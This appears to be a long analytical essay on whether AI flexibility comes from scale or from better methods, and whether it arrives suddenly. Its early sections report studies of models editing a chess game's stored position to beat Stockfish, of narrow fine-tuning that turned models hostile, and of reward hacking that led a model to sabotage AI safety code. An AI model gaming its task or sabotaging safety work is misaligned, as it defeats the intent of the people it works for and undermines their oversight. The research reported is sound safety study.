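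Language models are usually much worse at chess than specialist engines. In 2023, people who tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct estimated its rating at around 1750, about the level of a good club player. OpenAI had trained it on general text, which includes records of chess games. From such text, a model like this also learns about chess programs, computer files and cheating.

Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested what such models would do in a game they couldn't expect to win. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), they told models to beat the chess engine Stockfish and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. "Specification gaming" means achieving a stated goal in a way that the person who set it didn't intend. In these tests, it included altering the game's stored position so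 that Stockfish was losing.

OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, tried to interfere with the game in 37% of its matches and won 6% of its matches that way. DeepSeek's R1, another reasoning model, tried in 11% but never succeeded. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. A later version of the paper reports that OpenAI's newer model o3 also often interfered with the game without any hint.

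Critics object that the instruction was to win, not to play fairly. A model might reasonably have seen the task as a computer puzzle, especially since honest play was almost hopeless and the researchers had given it access to the computer. The rates are also hard to reproduce because companies change their models. Bondarenko and colleagues saw o1-preview's rate fall during their tests and suspected that OpenAI had updated it.

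These objections matter more for whether the models were dishonest than for the question of domains. Stockfish ran on the same computer and was by far the better chess player. But it had no way to represent the stored position as a file that somebody could change, so it couldn't cheat or detect cheating by its opponent. The language models could treat the game as one part of a larger system.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked beyond chess and found specification gaming in reasoning models from every frontier AI company. Training models to reason with reinforcement learning substantially increased it. Models did it more often when they put more effort into reasoning, which uses more inference compute. Standard countermeasures applied while the models were running didn't fully eliminate it. But in most of the test environments at least one model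 rarely did it, so those environments didn't force it.

For these general models, then, more compute did make them more likely to step outside the task as people had intended it. The reason may be that the models picked up specific tricks that earned rewards in training and applied them elsewhere, or that training in reasoning makes any model search more widely for solutions. Researchers outside the companies can't tell which, because they don't have access to the training environments.

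### Narrow training that spreads

Training a general model on one subject can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions on other subjects, about 20% of its replies were harmful or hostile, such as a recommendation that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such replies. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

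Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class, so the code alone can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters, and the model may have learned something like "be the kind of assistant that harms its user".

Later studies found the same effect with other material. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers traced it partly to patterns in the model's internal activity associated with a villainous character, and could largely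 undo it with a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

The effect can also arise without anybody choosing harmful examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks where it could learn to cheat the tests. Once it learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting mostly prevented the other bad behavior, although the model still cheated.

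All these experiments applied narrow extra training to a general model. GPT-4o already contained ideas about honesty, harm and fictional villains, and it used the same parameters for code as for conversation. Training on six thousand examples takes a tiny amount of compute compared with the original training. A chess engine trained on six thousand terrible games would get worse at chess, but it has no wider character for the games to change. The results also concern models' inclinations rather than their abilities, and giving a hostile answer falls far short of escaping human control.

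### What would count as leaving the domain

A clear case would involve a system trained in only one domain. The system would have to affect something outside that domain in a way that helped it reach its objective, without anyone retraining it or connecting it to new tools. Showing that compute was the cause would also require a smaller version of the same system that didn't do this.

No known case meets this standard. AlphaZero moved from chess to shogi because people retrained it. The models that interfered with chess games, and those that narrow training made hostile, were general from the start. Bird and Layzell's evolved radio doesn't count either, because radio waves were always part of its environment.

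The closest example may be one that Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One program, evolved by trial and error, learned to place its pieces extremely far away. These moves were legal, but the opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed when they tried to store a board big enough to include them, so the evolved program won.

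This meets most of the conditions, and it shows that a short list of permitted outputs isn't always safe. But it didn't result from large amounts of compute, and the program didn't need to know what memory was. It could find the trick by chance because a crash brought an immediate win and it could play repeatedly. A program can learn to resist human operators this way only if its training includes operators who try to stop it, and there are no such operators in games of five-in-a-row.

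## Does flexibility come from scale or from better methods?

AI systems have become much more flexible since GPT-3. Over the same years, developers used far more compute and better methods, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible. The answer affects who could build a dangerous system. Only a few rich companies can afford the largest training runs, but anyone who learned a better method could use it.

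### Putting a number on better methods

Researchers separate the effects of scale and better methods by asking how much compute an older method would have needed to do equally well. A method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold every year, then after two years developers can match an old result with 1/36 of the compute, so a run of 10^25 operations achieves what would once have taken 3.6 × 10^26. If they also use four times as much physical compute each year, the run is 16 times larger after two years, and the combined gain is 16 × 36 = 576. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add together, better methods account for about 56% of the combined gain.

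The sixfold figure is a central estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They needed a measure of ability that would work across many years, because old models score zero on the newest tests and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. So they put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

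Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

The parameter k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained several sizes of model within each family using the same method, so differences in capability came mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

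This estimate is fragile because each family had only four models. Two families imply fourfold or fivefold annual gains, while the third implies a twentyfold gain, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Their full range runs from a factor of 1, meaning no gain, to a factor of 50. The "method" also includes the choice of training data.

Other estimates differ by even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts an earlier figure of about threefold a year with its own range of 16 to 60. Over two years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to 9-fold and a sixtyfold gain to 3,600-fold. Part of the gap arises because the estimates measure different things. The higher range is based on the models that reach a given capability with the least computing power, and it includes improvements to the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text.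 The earlier figure covers only text prediction, up to 2023.

Even compute and method are hard to separate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers must work hard just to keep ever larger groups of faster chips busy. If they succeed, the chips stay as busy as last year and the company trains a bigger model, so an outsider would attribute the whole improvement to compute.

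### Methods that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the gains. They took a small modern Transformer, swapped its newer components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components had made training less than twice as efficient, and all of them together had made it less than ten times as efficient. Yet an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

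Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at scale. Before Transformers, language models often used a network called an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations gives a factor of 352.

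A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributes a factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes contribute 2.6. Multiplied by the Transformer's gain, these come to roughly 3,360. The Transformer and the better rule account for 88% of that total, measured in logarithms, and the benefits of both depend on scale. For a developer limited to 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the whole decade's progress was perhaps twentyfold.

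The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, since the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope of either curve would change it a lot, and 3,360 is still well short of 22,000. But if the pattern is right, the contributions of compute and method can't be separated, because the benefit of the better method depends on how much compute is used.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates how the benefit of a better method can depend on compute. It uses a deliberately extreme formula in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the method and T is training compute. If A is 10 and T is 5, capability is 25. Raising A to 100 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better method. With T at 20, the same improvement doubles capability from 200 to 400.

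The paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for other methods. Past progress is therefore a poor guide to how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that compute mattered more than methods at the frontier, where higher training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Developers' own techniques and shared advances mattered more among weaker models. These findings are compatible with the LSTM experiments, since a company can gain a lot from extra compute only if its method can use that compute.

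### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had worked on the 2020 scaling laws, wrote in December 2026 that most of the recent growth in capabilities came from algorithmic progress (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out a year earlier.

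Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. Such errors matter for the studies above because outsiders who overestimate the compute behind the newest models will underestimate how much the methods have improved.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that the disclosed figure includes the training that follows text prediction. A commenter there noted that the disclosure's word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26.

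Some evidence comes from reinforcement learning, or training from rewards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists three successive Claude Sonnet models that had nearly identical loss at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test conditions weren't identical, and reinforcement learning also uses compute, but these gains didn't come from the better text prediction that scaling laws describe.

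OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a text predictor on a huge body of data. From the loss figures he published for OpenAI, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A curve of loss against time can't show whether the cause was more compute, better data or a new method. Radar Digital reports that progress on measures of what the models can do did not speed up to the same extent.

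Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The reason is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times as much labour would make progress only 3.5 times as fast if compute stayed the same, but ten times as fast if compute also grew tenfold. The exponents behind these figures are one modeller's choice, but the need for compute as well as labour in research explains how a company can train fairly small models and still need enormous amounts of compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.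 Some of that presumably went on running models for customers. The rest helped pay for the experiments behind the better methods.

### Puzzles and games without instructions

General capability scores mix flexibility with knowledge. The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's visual puzzles, are the most direct measure of flexibility. For years, scale barely improved results on the original version. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored 5% in 2024. Then o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much inference compute, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Chollet concluded at the time that enlarging the older models would not have been enough to produce this result.

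A task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The rules are new to the solver and often combine several steps. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each task.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on whether they finish and how many actions they take, so a program gains little by trying everything.

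ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, uses two setups for the games. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses its developer's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. Scores from the two aren't comparable:

| Test | System | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
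|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI o3 | May 2025 | 3% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | November 2025 | 24% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

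The o3 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the launch figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported the November 2026 results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The competition entry had a tight limit on computing costs and spent only $0.20 per task, so its 24% isn't a fair measure of what larger systems could do at the time.

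The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes comparisons of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two figures came from different setups. The fairer comparison still shows a very large increase, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The same trained model produced both of Astra's scores, so training compute can't explain the 37-point gap between them. Longer reasoning can't explain it either, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 96.7% in the adapted setup with the reasoning effort set to "none". The better result was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098. In the standard setup, more reasoning effort didn't consistently help, as Astra scored 35.2% on "none" and 17.5% on "low". The adapted software let Astra keep hold of what it had already worked out, and probably didn't make the model more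 able.

Astra also learned quickly within each game, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in the adapted setup. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. According to its notes, Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules and symbols, then used them to plan. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners. A much smaller model won a prize for open-source entries in mid-2026 with a similar approach, treating each game as a programming problem (ARC Prize, 2026).

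This doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale. AI companies usually keep their training compute and data secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra needed a larger training run or practised on thousands of similar games. Such practice would matter under Chollet's definition of intelligence, by which a system is less intelligent if it needs more prior knowledge or experience to reach the same level of skill. The action count leaves this practice out because it covers only experience within the game.

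ARC Prize's analysis, which Chollet reviewed before publication, is the best guide to his current view. ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in what frontier models can do, but doesn't call it artificial general intelligence. Astra has the flexibility to master an unfamiliar game, which a chess engine lacks. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, so it is unclear how far that flexibility extends beyond games.

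### Would a different kind of AI need less?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued in *The New Yorker* in August 2025 that scaling language models would not be enough. In his account, companies had turned to refining existing models after the main training because bigger training runs were bringing smaller improvements. He compared this to souping up a car instead of building a better one, and doubted that it would lead to general intelligence.

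The first Claude Sonnet comparisons support his claim that larger text predictors weren't the main source of progress. But he also expected the refinements to bring only modest gains, and that forecast looks wrong now that the best ARC-AGI-3 scores in the standard setup have risen from under 1% to 79% in a year. Even if scaling alone isn't enough, a system can improve very fast by other means.

Like Newport, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects language models to level off before they can do everything people can. But in his 2025 essay series *Foom & Doom*, he argues that researchers could eventually discover a learning method like the one in the human cortex, and that it might need surprisingly little compute. In his view, a small group could then build something very dangerous without a giant data centre.

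Human beings, whose brains run on about 20 watts, are his main evidence that such a method exists. In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match it, with a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's learning up to that age would take about 10^24 operations. That is only about three times what training GPT-3 took, and a hundredth of the 10^26 operations that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below.

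One objection is that the sum leaves out evolution, which spent hundreds of millions of years finding the method. Byrnes reasonably replies that the genome is far too small to store most of what an adult knows, so people must learn it during their lives. But evolution still had to find a way of learning that worked, and researchers would have to do the same. If Tadepalli is right that testing ideas takes compute, a brain-like method could need little compute to run but a great deal to discover. Another difficulty, based on the LSTM experiments, is that a good method might look unimpressive in small trials.

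### An enlarged primate brain

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Human flexibility is evidence for scale if our brain is only a bigger version of the chimpanzee's, and evidence for better methods if it has a new design.

In 2009, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, close to the number expected in a primate brain of that size. They described ours as a scaled-up primate brain. But size alone isn't what counts. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a person's, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and its cortex has only about a third as many as ours. Primates also pack their neurons much more tightly than rodents do, so primate brains gain more from growing. Similarly, the Transformer's better design gave it greater returns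 to scale than the LSTM.

However, neuron counts can't rule out changes in how neurons are connected. The pathways people use for language are more developed than their counterparts in chimpanzees, and some genes found only in humans affect how the cortex grows. The evidence fits the view that the human brain is a larger primate brain with some important changes, but nobody knows how much the size and the changes each contributed.

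Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that a few million years of evolution had produced enormous gains in ability from a brain roughly four times as large and somewhat better designed. He saw no sign that the returns were running out. In his debates with Ngo, he also stressed that evolution shaped human brains for problems such as making tools and outwitting rivals, yet they were good enough to get people to the Moon. He infers that general ability doesn't need separate training for every task, and that machines could go well past the human level.

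Ngo's 2020 report puts more weight on what people learn from one another. Humans had brains of about the modern size long before they had writing or science, so brain size alone can't explain those inventions. Knowledge had to build up over many generations. Ngo expected AI systems to benefit even more from this kind of learning, because developers can copy them and they can share what they learn. On his account, the human case is weaker evidence for scale alone, since a large brain with little to learn from would achieve much less.

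Both of them think AI could surpass people, so the human case doesn't show which of them is right about AI. It is also a single case, in which brain size, wiring and culture all changed over the same few million years. AI developers, unlike evolution, can change one factor at a time.

### Training old and new methods side by side

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes part of the experiment that would separate the effects of scale and better methods. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 method would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new method looks about 3.3 times as efficient. To see how much of that gain depends on scale, the company should also train a model with the 2026 method and the 2025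 budget. If the old method would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the new method is 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale, and the rest of its advantage appears only with the larger budget.

To apply this to flexibility, a company would need four models, one for each combination of old or new method and small or large budget. It would train them all on the same data, with no practice on ARC-style games, and then test them on new games that none of its staff had seen. Suppose the scores were as follows:

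| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 5% | 10% |
| New method | 15% | 60% |

In this invented result, neither change achieves much by itself, and most of the gain comes from combining them. A score of 55% in the top right corner would have pointed to scale, and the same score in the bottom left would have pointed to the method. The work on LSTMs gives some reason to expect the combined pattern, but it measured loss in small models, which isn't the same as flexibility.

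Training a model with the old method and the large budget is the expensive part of the comparison, because a company would pay for a full-sized training run to get a model it already expected to be worse. Companies can estimate the result more cheaply by extending the scaling curves of their old methods. Davidson wants them to publish such comparisons, which they could probably already make every few months.

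## Does flexibility arrive suddenly or by degrees?

Flexibility might rise steadily as compute grows, or it might stay low and then jump. Training models at two compute budgets can't show which happens between them. A steady rise would let developers learn from slightly dangerous systems before they build very dangerous ones, but with a sudden jump they might go straight from a harmless system to one they can't stop.

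### Intelligence as a yes-or-no property

In 2023, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in detail that general intelligence arrives suddenly. He claimed that a system either has it or lacks it, with nothing in between, and that a system that has it works differently from its predecessors and sooner or later becomes far more capable.

Ruthenis's main comparison is with Turing completeness. A computing system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any calculation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A system that falls slightly short can never do some calculations, so it doesn't count as almost universal. Ruthenis thinks human understanding is universal in a similar sense, in that people can form a concept of anything that follows rules and then use it as a building block, as when a chess player sees a series of moves as one strategy. Some things are too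 complicated to hold in one's head, but he attributes this to limited memory, which pen and paper can ease.

Ruthenis draws some of his evidence from animals. An octopus has skills that people lack, but people can still work out what it is doing and why. If intelligence were only a collection of special skills, he would expect some animals to carry out successful plans that nobody could make sense of.

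A general system must also be able to plan with the concepts it forms. If someone forgot everything about noughts and crosses, then heard the rules again and had an hour to think, they would probably realise that the centre square is valuable and beat an opponent that moves at random. AlphaZero would have to play practice games to learn the same thing. Ruthenis expects that a system with this human ability would form one concept, use it to form the next, and continue without waiting for experiments or more training. This feedback loop is why he thinks a general system would become far more capable than any system before it.

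He doesn't expect this to happen instantly. The general part might at first be a minor component of a network that mostly relies on learned routines, just as humans had modern brains for thousands of years before they built civilisations. From the outside, the system would look like an unusually good version of an earlier kind of AI. He thinks it would probably be too capable to contain by the time anyone could see the difference.

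### A small leap, or an old one

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, asked why the leap wouldn't end at or below the human level. People have general intelligence by Ruthenis's account, yet a typical person couldn't take over the world, so researchers could safely study an AI that made the leap but was no more capable than a typical person. Ruthenis answered that people are limited by their brains' computing power and their inability to rewrite their own instincts, and that there was no reason for an AI to stop at the same point. Its developers wouldn't know it had crossed the threshold, so they would keep training it. Shah then suggested giving nearly human-level systems more resources very slowly, so that a mildly superhuman system would appear before a vastly superhuman one.

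Shah's suggestion works only if developers go slowly. But it shows that even if general intelligence is a yes-or-no property, ability doesn't have to jump when a system acquires it. Shah accepted that a kind of universality might be yes-or-no, but he expected it to appear when steadily improving skills passed some level, with no great change in what the system could do.

He also doubted that the new feedback loop would outpace existing ones, since AI already helps researchers build better AI. Ruthenis replied that existing data may contain enough information for many new discoveries, which a fast thinker could make without new experiments. Narrow AI systems, for example, had used existing data to find better ways to predict how proteins fold, which shows that the data contained more than people had found. But those systems learned through ordinary training and didn't build on their own concepts,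 so they provide little evidence of how fast the new loop would run. If AI research needs chips for experiments, as Kaplan says, an AI doing that research would have to wait for those experiments too.

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with Turing completeness. Very simple systems can be Turing complete, including a computer with only one type of instruction and Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. Engineers built general-purpose computers decades ago and combined them with planning programs, but no leap followed. If general intelligence is similar, many animals and some old computer programs may already have it. People would then stand out because of the knowledge they have built up and shared through language, which fits Ngo's point that modern-sized brains came long before writing or science. The commenter added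 that people once found animals mysterious and gradually learned to understand them.

Ruthenis thought his threshold was higher, because a general system must be able to plan with any new concept as soon as it forms one. The commenter thought other animals could do this too. The octopus example can't resolve this disagreement, because people might not notice a plan they couldn't understand.

### When a steady cause has a sudden effect

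A third commenter found it strange to give GPT-4 a score of zero for general intelligence, and offered a geometric series as a better picture. One way to read it is to suppose that each idea a system has leads, on average, to r further ideas. The first idea leads to r more, those lead to r², and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

| r | Total ideas | Increase over the row above |
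|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | – |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | no limit | no limit |

The cause rises by the same amount in every row, but the effect grows faster and faster until it has no limit. The only notable change inside the system when r reaches 1 is that each idea now leads to one new idea that replaces it.

Growth without limit can still be slow. When r is exactly 1, each round adds one idea, so 100 rounds produce 100 ideas, like a nuclear reactor running at constant power. Explosive growth needs an r above 1 and can be hard to recognise early. After ten rounds, r values of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 have produced about 7, 10 and 16 ideas. After 100 rounds, they have produced about 10, 100 and 138,000. Anyone able to measure r would see it approaching 1, which is hard to detect from the total alone.

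The length of task that an AI can complete follows a similar curve, because errors at each step add up, as in Aguirre's example. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the number of steps that a model can complete half the time if it never corrects its mistakes. The number is ln 0.5 ÷ ln p, where p is the model's accuracy per step. That is about 7 steps if p is 90%, 69 if it is 99%, and 693 if it is 99.9%. When p is near 100%, the formula is close to 0.69 ÷ (1 − p), which has the same shape as the sum above.

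Sinha and colleagues then gave language models a list of words, each with a number, told them which word to look up at each turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for more turns. Even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The models also made more mistakes once the conversation contained earlier ones, an effect the simple formula ignores. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but having them reason before answering did. When models had to do all the steps in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four without reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 with it.

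### Jumps in test scores

Language models at first seemed to give direct evidence of sudden leaps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' scores. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then improved sharply. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and OpenAI suggested its design might be the reason. But Google's PaLM, with a similar design and about eight times as much compute, did better than chance.

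Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring created most of these jumps. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is correct:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 2 | 1% |
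| 60% | 3 | 8% |
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 100% | 5 | 100% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted how many digits GPT-3 got wrong, instead of how many whole answers, the jump disappeared. When they asked many more questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

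Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They found that on six of the tests, small models' cross-entropy loss improved while their scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that the improvement in loss didn't help predict when the scores would rise.

When assessing danger, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because a password with one wrong character doesn't work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a recent example from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22, only six more, but it was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

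### Jumps that remain under a smoother measure

Later research found that scoring doesn't explain everything. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random starting points for each size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that hadn't. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error.

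The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where successful models first appeared. But they appeared well before most models of that size succeeded, so training many small models could reveal an ability before it became common.

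Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside language models when they learn a new ability. In one task, models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. All the larger ones did, and each model that learned did so abruptly, at an unpredictable point in training. The jump coincided with a change in attention patterns, which control how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. Copying a few of the new patterns into the version of the model from just before the jump gave that version most of the ability.

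*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this kind of evidence for showing that a large model works differently from a small one, rather than just scoring better. The evidence supports Ruthenis's claim that training can suddenly assemble a new mechanism. But each mechanism Baherwani and colleagues found served a particular skill, and different models acquired them at different times. A network could learn thousands of skills this way and still improve smoothly overall. Ruthenis's argument requires a single mechanism that makes a system good at everything, and nobody has found one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the workings of neural networks, treats it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

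Broad measures tend to rise smoothly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a study that predicted language models' scores on two large collections of tests after a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. The paper's own survey found only a few tasks on which models jumped from chance to over 90% in one step. The two jumps it describes each spanned a compute increase of roughly tenfold or more, so tests at smaller intervals might have shown a gentler rise.

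### A profile instead of a scale

Asking whether general intelligence arrives suddenly or by degrees assumes that it is a single thing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that AI is climbing a single scale from narrow to human-level to superhuman (*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. A system is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goal in more kinds of environment, but there is no neutral way to decide how much each kind of goal or environment should count.

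Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in practical planning, and another scores 50 and 60. If both subjects count equally, the first system has the higher average, 60 to 55. If planning counts double, the second does, 57 to 50. Legg and Hutter's formula gives a single answer only because they chose a weighting.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people are narrow too, since they can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or function in the deep sea. AI systems have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which the two philosophers call "strange intelligence". For example, a change too small for a person to see can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Later experiments showed that the classifier was responding consistently to real features that people can't see, although critics had taken such errors as proof that it understood nothing. People fall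 for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that "narrow" and "general" have no sharp boundary. Ngo's spectrum already allowed for that, but it had only one dimension. The words remain useful for clear cases, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any reasonable standard. A single scale may also work better for language models than they suggest. The DeepMind paper cites an analysis of eight tests in which one factor explained much of the variation between models and rose smoothly as compute grew about 100,000-fold. But those models had similar designs and training, so the same factor might not describe a very different kind of AI.

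### What warning people could expect

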